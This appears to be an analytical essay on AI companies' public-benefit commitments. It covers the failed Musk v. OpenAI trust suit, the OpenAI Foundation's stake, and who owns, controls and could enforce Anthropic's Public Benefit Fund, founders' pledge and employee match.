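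OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to throw out Musk's trust claim, arguing that there was no trust and that he had no standing to enforce one. Traditionally, only an attorney general could sue to enforce a charitable trust. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk could sue as a donor, relying partly on a 2005 case. In that case, a donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, on condition that the money would move to another medical school if the university failed to meet the terms. The court let the donor sue even though the attorney general could also have sued. Gonzalez Rogers also held that Musk had standing even though he had given much of the money through intermediaries, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports.

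The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and they answered only the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that he would have a hard time there, according to Fortune (2026).

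The time limits were three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Musk's claims therefore risked being too late if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018, and in September 2020 Musk complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". His best reply was that nobody had told him how high the profit cap was or that the nonprofit had transferred nearly all its assets.

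The law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) stress in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the jury never decided whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission. The verdict is therefore weak evidence that the restructuring was lawful, and better evidence of how little control an informal understanding gives a donor. Before the trial, Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor can't control a nonprofit's choice to convert. The January ruling was more favorable to donors, because it let Musk go to trial based on emails and founding papers. But it was one trial judge's reading of California law, and few donors can afford years of litigation as Musk could.

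A donor who wants to protect a charity's mission should write the terms into a gift agreement, require a yearly report on whether the charity is meeting them, and name another charity to receive the money if it isn't. The donor in the professorship case had named another charity. Regular reports would also make a donor less likely to miss the deadline for suing. The attorney general has more time, since California allows ten years for such a case, but the intended beneficiaries still depend on the attorney general choosing to sue.

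### If OpenAI sells shares to the public

The verdict removed one obstacle to a stock market listing, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) described the plan as still on track. According to Inside Philanthropy, OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public but said it had not decided when.

A stock market listing would make the Foundation's shares much easier to sell, which would remove one reason for giving slowly. Selling new shares in the listing would also reduce the Foundation's percentage of the company, but not the value of its stake if the price were fair. If OpenAI issued new shares to give the US government the 5% stake that Altman has reportedly suggested, the Foundation's stake would lose value, because the company would receive nothing in return.

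The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from the Class N shares, so it would not lose control just because its percentage stake fell. With some exceptions, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that vote for directors. Outside investors might press the Foundation to give up this power, perhaps by paying more for the company's shares if it did. The Foundation's board could agree after giving California 21 days' notice.

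A daily share price would also make the financial cost of caution more visible. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March. If the safety committee halted a major release and the company's value fell by 10%, a 26% stake would lose about $22 billion, nearly as much as the Foundation has pledged to spend. The committee's members have a duty to put safety first, but the grants they oversee as Foundation directors depend on the share price.

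Bad business news would have the same effect on the grants. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly results were running nearly 20% below its projections, according to a report linked from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation could protect its grants by selling some shares soon after a listing and investing the money elsewhere. Because most of its directors also run the company, investors might read the sales as a sign that insiders expected the price to fall, so a published schedule of small, regular sales would be safer.

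## Testing Anthropic's commitments

The OpenAI Foundation, a separate charity, owns the shares that OpenAI set aside for the public, while Anthropic still owns the shares it has set aside. On October 18, 2026, a month before its stock market listing, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares. It said that, together with earlier pledges by its co-founders and staff, "roughly 20% of Anthropic shares will be dedicated to the public good". Those shares have very different owners, and outsiders have hardly any claim to most of them.

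### What makes up the 20%

Anthropic didn't break down the 20% figure, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), but a rough split is possible. The Fund's 846,840,960 shares were 5% of the company's fully diluted shares on June 30, 2026, so there were about 16.9 billion in all. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). They have pledged 80% of their shares, or about 1.34 billion in total. The rest of the 20% must be shares pledged by employees and the shares Anthropic adds to match them.

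| Part | Shares | Share of the June total | Value at the $83 offer price | Who owns them now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | 5% | $70 billion | A subsidiary of Anthropic |
| Co-founders' pledge | About 1.34 billion | About 8% | $112 billion | The co-founders |
| Employees' pledges and the match | About 1.2 billion | About 7% | $99 billion | Employees, Anthropic and any charities already paid |
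| Total | About 3.4 billion | 20% | $281 billion | |

The employees' row is the remainder, and because "roughly 20%" is rounded, it could easily be off by a percentage point. The founders' row is firmer and matches Canelakes' estimate of $112 billion. Only the 5% in the Fund was new in October.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors. The Trust isn't part of the 20% because it has no claim on Anthropic's money.

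| | Public Benefit Fund | Co-founders' pledge | Employee match | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is due? | Whatever Anthropic's board decides | 80% of the founders' shares | Shares to match those that employees pledge | No money |
| What triggers it? | A board decision | No stated event or date | An employee's pledge | Nothing |
| Who receives it? | Undecided | Causes the founders choose | Charities | Nobody |
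| Who can compel it? | Nobody outside the company | Nobody | Probably employees who have signed up | The company and some shareholders can sue the trustees, but not for a payment |
| Who checks it? | Anthropic and its auditors | The public, in part, through securities filings | Anthropic and its auditors | Mainly the trustees themselves |
| Who can change it? | Anthropic's board | Each founder | Anthropic, at least for new staff | Founders and employees acting together can overrule it |

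### What the Public Benefit Fund owns

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) made the 5% contribution "subject to stockholder approval". Eight days later, the company filed a registration statement, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, which reported that it had already contributed the shares. Token Runner found no mention of a shareholder vote in the filing. The shareholders may have approved the contribution in writing, which shareholders of a private Delaware company can do without a meeting.

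The shares went to Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, LLC, which Anthropic wholly owns. A company that puts its own shares into its own subsidiary hasn't yet given anything away. If Anthropic paid a dividend, the Fund's portion would go to a business that Anthropic controls. For accounting purposes, the shares don't count as outstanding while the Fund holds them. Other shareholders bear the cost only when the shares, or the money from selling them, leave the corporate group.

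Under the terms in the October filing, Anthropic's board decides what the Fund distributes until the board approves a governance structure. The board can donate, transfer or sell the shares. Anthropic said in its announcement that it would share more about the structure "in the coming months".

The Fund holds Class N shares, which have no votes but carry the same rights to dividends and sale proceeds as the Class A shares that the public can buy. Class N shares generally convert to Class A when an unaffiliated buyer or recipient gets them, so an independent charity would probably receive voting shares.

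At the offer price of $83, the holding was worth $70.3 billion. It was worth $75.3 billion at $88.91, the closing price on the second day of trading, according to Zinner. This is large even compared with the biggest foundations' holdings, though less than half of the $167 billion that the OpenAI Foundation reported. If the Fund could sell every share at $83 and divide the proceeds among the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get a single payment of about $100.

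The Fund's percentage has already fallen. Anthropic issued 1,103,351,354 new shares in the public offering and 313,253,007 in a private sale to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). Adding these to the June total gives about 18.4 billion shares, of which the Fund has 4.6%. Any shares granted to employees since June would lower this a little further. The Fund lost no money, because the buyers paid $83 a share, but its terms don't seem to entitle it to extra shares when the company issues more.

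### The 2% steps

Anthropic's board may add to the Fund as the company grows. The announcement tied these additions to the company's value, while the filing ties them to the share price. The filing's test is stricter because selling $117 billion of shares added that amount to Anthropic's value without raising the share price.

The first milestone is 50% above the offer price, and each later one is 50% above the one before. Anthropic reaches a milestone only if the closing price was above it on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days. The average price over the ten days before Anthropic issues the shares must also be above the milestone. A brief surge therefore won't count, and the first addition can't happen before April 2027.

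At each milestone, the board "may, in its discretion" issue the Fund new shares worth up to 2% of the company. The table compares a board that never issues these shares with one that always issues the maximum, assuming that Anthropic issues no other shares and the Fund keeps all of its own.

| Milestone | Share price | Fund's value if the board adds nothing | Fund's value if the board adds the maximum | Fund's stake with the maximum |
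|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $70 billion | $70 billion | 4.6% |
| First | $124.50 | $105 billion | $151 billion | 6.5% |
| Second | $186.75 | $158 billion | $297 billion | 8.3% |
| Third | $280.13 | $237 billion | $552 billion | 10.1% |

By the third milestone, the board would have discretion over about $315 billion, more than four times what the Fund has now. A board under pressure from investors could add nothing to the Fund at any milestone without breaking a promise.

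Anthropic compares the plan to the escalating share awards that technology companies often give their executives, and says it is "instead directing that equity to the public benefit". An executive whose contract promises shares when the company reaches a certain price can sue if the company doesn't deliver them. The Fund has no such contract, and because Anthropic controls the Fund, it wouldn't sue even if it had one.

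The OpenAI Foundation's warrant pays nothing unless OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, while Anthropic could pass its first milestone, a value of about $2.3 trillion, within months. But the Foundation owns its warrant, and OpenAI's board can't cancel it alone. Anthropic could combine its earlier milestones with this protection by giving an independent charity a warrant for 2% at each one. This would dilute its shareholders no more than the announced plan already allows.

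### The case for a flexible form

Anthropic says it chose an LLC over a charity "to give adjustability between different forms of giving". It mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers whom AI has harmed. The company has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, but thinks the pace of progress may call for "bolder approaches". A charity could make many of these payments too, but it would have to show that each one served a charitable purpose. That could be hard for a scheme that paid everyone in an occupation, because some of them might not be poor.

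American tax law may be another reason for using an LLC rather than a private foundation. Because Anthropic's co-founders control more than half of the votes, the limit on private foundations' holdings would probably have forced a foundation to sell most of these shares within about five years. An LLC is also not subject to the rule that private foundations pay out 5% of their assets each year, which would be $3.5 billion a year on a $70.3 billion holding.

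Anthropic also keeps the Fund separate from public-spirited work that also helps its business, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits on its AI model Claude. If it keeps to this division, outsiders will find it much easier to see what the Fund has given up. The racial equity pledges of 2020 were hard to judge because banks counted profitable mortgages alongside grants.

These arguments justify flexibility about how to give, but not Anthropic's freedom to give nothing. An independent trust or LLC could also choose between grants and cash payments, and Patagonia's owners found a structure outside the private foundation rules that still prevented them from taking the shares back. The better defence of Anthropic's choice is that it is temporary. Designing a body to spend $70 billion takes longer than the few weeks before a listing, and setting the shares aside first meant investors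 knew about the plan when they bought. This defence will weaken if Anthropic's board is still deciding everything in two or three years.

Experts told the Associated Press, in a story that ABC News republished, that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thinks the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Handing over the Fund's shares would be such a test, because the other shareholders would lose nothing until then.

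Anthropic publishes a report on itself every year, more often than Delaware requires. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) reviews the company's progress on five goals, including that everyone shares AI's benefits, and ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". But the company sets the goals and assesses its own results. For the Fund, a one-page list of shares held, shares sold and recipients paid would be more useful than a long report.

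### Who could sue over the Fund

State attorneys general obtained concessions from OpenAI because a charity's assets were at stake. They probably have no comparable power over shares that a for-profit company has placed in its own subsidiary. If Anthropic gave the shares to a charity, attorneys general would have that power, and the charity could also sue to protect the shares.

Investors have somewhat more power, because people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material false statement in the registration statement without proving that Anthropic lied. The statement that the Fund holds 846,840,960 shares is therefore probably reliable. But such a lawsuit compensates investors for their own losses, and they would be better off if the Fund gave away less than expected. Their rights as shareholders in a public benefit corporation wouldn't help much either, because that status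 doesn't require the company to make any payment.

Anthropic has also said that none of the Fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political giving. According to Token Runner, this promise is in the announcement but not in the registration statement. The limit is sensible, given how much political influence $70 billion could buy. Anthropic could make the promise harder to abandon by writing it into the Fund's governing documents and giving someone outside the company the right to enforce it.

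### The co-founders' pledge

At the offer price, each co-founder's shares were worth about $20 billion. A founder who keeps the pledge would give away about $16 billion and have $4 billion left. The founders made the pledge in 2021, when they founded Anthropic and its shares were worth very little, so they did not know how much it would cost them. That is to their credit, but it also means that until now, keeping the pledge had not required them to give up a large sum of money.

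The wording leaves unclear what the 80% applies to. Anthropic describes the pledge as 80% of the founders' equity, while Fortune (2026) described it in June as 80% of their wealth. The two are nearly the same for someone who owns little besides Anthropic shares, but they could differ. If a founder sold 100 million of their 240 million shares and bought other investments, 80% of the original holding would be 192 million shares, while 80% of the remaining shares would be 112 million, a difference worth $6.6 billion at the offer price. A founder could remove the doubt by stating a number of shares.

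Anthropic's description of the pledge also doesn't specify a date or recipients. Nobody could sue a founder who changed their mind, and a founder's heirs would owe nothing unless the will required the gift. The poor record of Giving Pledge signatories who have died suggests that relying on wills is unwise.

Two features of the listing make this pledge easier to keep and to check than most. The founders no longer need their shares to control the company, because a single special share, Class F, carries their joint voting power. Lichtenberg notes that a co-founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how that share is voted. Founders of other companies often delay their giving because they would lose votes, but Anthropic's founders don't have that reason to wait. Directors and senior executives of listed American companies must also report gifts of their company's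 shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission, normally within two business days. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei are both directors, so the public will be able to see when they give shares away. A gift to a foundation or a donor-advised fund would count as a gift in these reports even if no working charity had received any money.

### The employee match

About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged some of their shares to charity, and the company matches their pledges with shares of its own. The match is the part of the 20% that most resembles a contract. An employee who joined the company or pledged shares because of the match could probably sue if Anthropic refused to pay it, as with any other promised benefit. The charity expecting the shares would have a weaker case, unless the agreement gave it rights.

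Anthropic has already recorded expenses for the match, totaling $541 million in 2025, or about 4% of its operating expenses. By comparison, the typical large American company gives 0.39% of its pre-tax profit to charity, mostly in cash. But Anthropic's figure is the accounting cost of shares, so it doesn't show how much charities received that year.

Anthropic can change the terms for new staff and has done so. In its 2023 job adverts, it offered to give three shares for each one an employee donated, up to half of the employee's grant. In later adverts, it offered to match donations one for one, up to a quarter of the grant. An employee with 1,000 shares could first pledge 500 and have Anthropic add 1,500, for a total of 2,000, but could later pledge only 250 and have Anthropic add 250, for a total of 500. The reduction is understandable for a company that has grown so much, but the match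 will add less to the 20% for each new employee than it did for each early one.

This part spreads decisions more widely than the other two because hundreds or thousands of employees choose the charities. Some will choose poorly, but no single person directs the money, and a charity that one employee drops can look for support from another.

### Who controls the board

Anthropic's directors decide what the Fund gives away, so whoever elects them has indirect power over it. A full board has seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four, and the shareholders elect the other three in a general vote.

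Anthropic designed the Trust to gain power gradually. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust would first elect one of five directors and eventually three. Since February 2026, it has had the right to elect four of seven. Zinner adds that one of those four seats requires an additional approval, so the Trust can freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority.

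The Trust's power comes from a single Class T share with no economic rights and no expiry date. The Trust has seats for five trustees, who choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. In November one seat was vacant, and the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested".

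The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote, so it decides the other three seats. New share issues can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share ends once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, public shareholders generally can't change the outcome of any vote.

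Neither share entitles anyone to a payment. The trustees can elect directors who favour generous giving, and the founders can do the same with their three seats, but the directors must then use their own judgment. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Even if all the trustees wanted the Fund to send $1 billion to displaced workers, they couldn't order it to. The workers couldn't sue the trustees for failing to try, either, because the trust is a purpose trust.

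The Trust's lack of money protects its independence. If Anthropic delayed a risky model and its share price fell by 10%, the Fund's holding would lose about $7 billion, but the trustees would lose nothing. The OpenAI Foundation's directors would face a harder decision, because the Foundation funds its grants with the shares that might fall. The four directors whom the Trust elects could also outvote the other three if they wanted to add 2% to the Fund at every milestone.

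The Trust's security depends on the people it is supposed to restrain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Requiring both groups' consent is better than letting the founders decide alone. But both groups own a great deal of Anthropic stock, and OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how quickly staff with valuable shares can side with management against a board. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance in general rather than for AI safety. Nobody on it represents the people who might receive money from the Fund.

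The founders' control reduces the risk that a takeover would threaten the Fund. Ben & Jerry's lost its independence when a larger company bought it, but nobody can win a shareholder vote to buy Anthropic while the founders oppose the sale. A buyer could still persuade them to sell. If an independent charity already owned the Fund's shares, it would receive its part of the sale price whatever the founders decided.

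### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

None of the other four large American developers seems to have given outsiders an enforceable right to a fixed share of its future AI profits. Their commitments are mostly ordinary corporate philanthropy, and some come from a founder rather than the company.

Google's loosely worded 2004 promise to give about 1% of its equity and profits still stands. In August 2025 it also promised $1 billion over three years for AI training and tools at American universities and nonprofits, partly as cloud computing credits. That is about $333 million a year, or 0.25% of what its parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2025.

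Microsoft promised in July 2025 to give schools, colleges and nonprofits more than $4 billion in cash and technology over five years. The stated amount and deadline make this promise easier to check than most pledges, although Microsoft decides how much its donated products are worth. The pledge averages about $800 million a year, or about 0.6% of the company's recent pre-tax profit.

Meta has released the weights of its Llama models free of charge, but it has no duty to do the same with later models. The best-known promise connected with the company is a personal one. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, said in 2015 that they would give away 99% of their shares during their lives. They too chose to give through an LLC, which they control.

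xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, but it had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC later reported. Its founder, Elon Musk, signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, which puts no obligation on the company.
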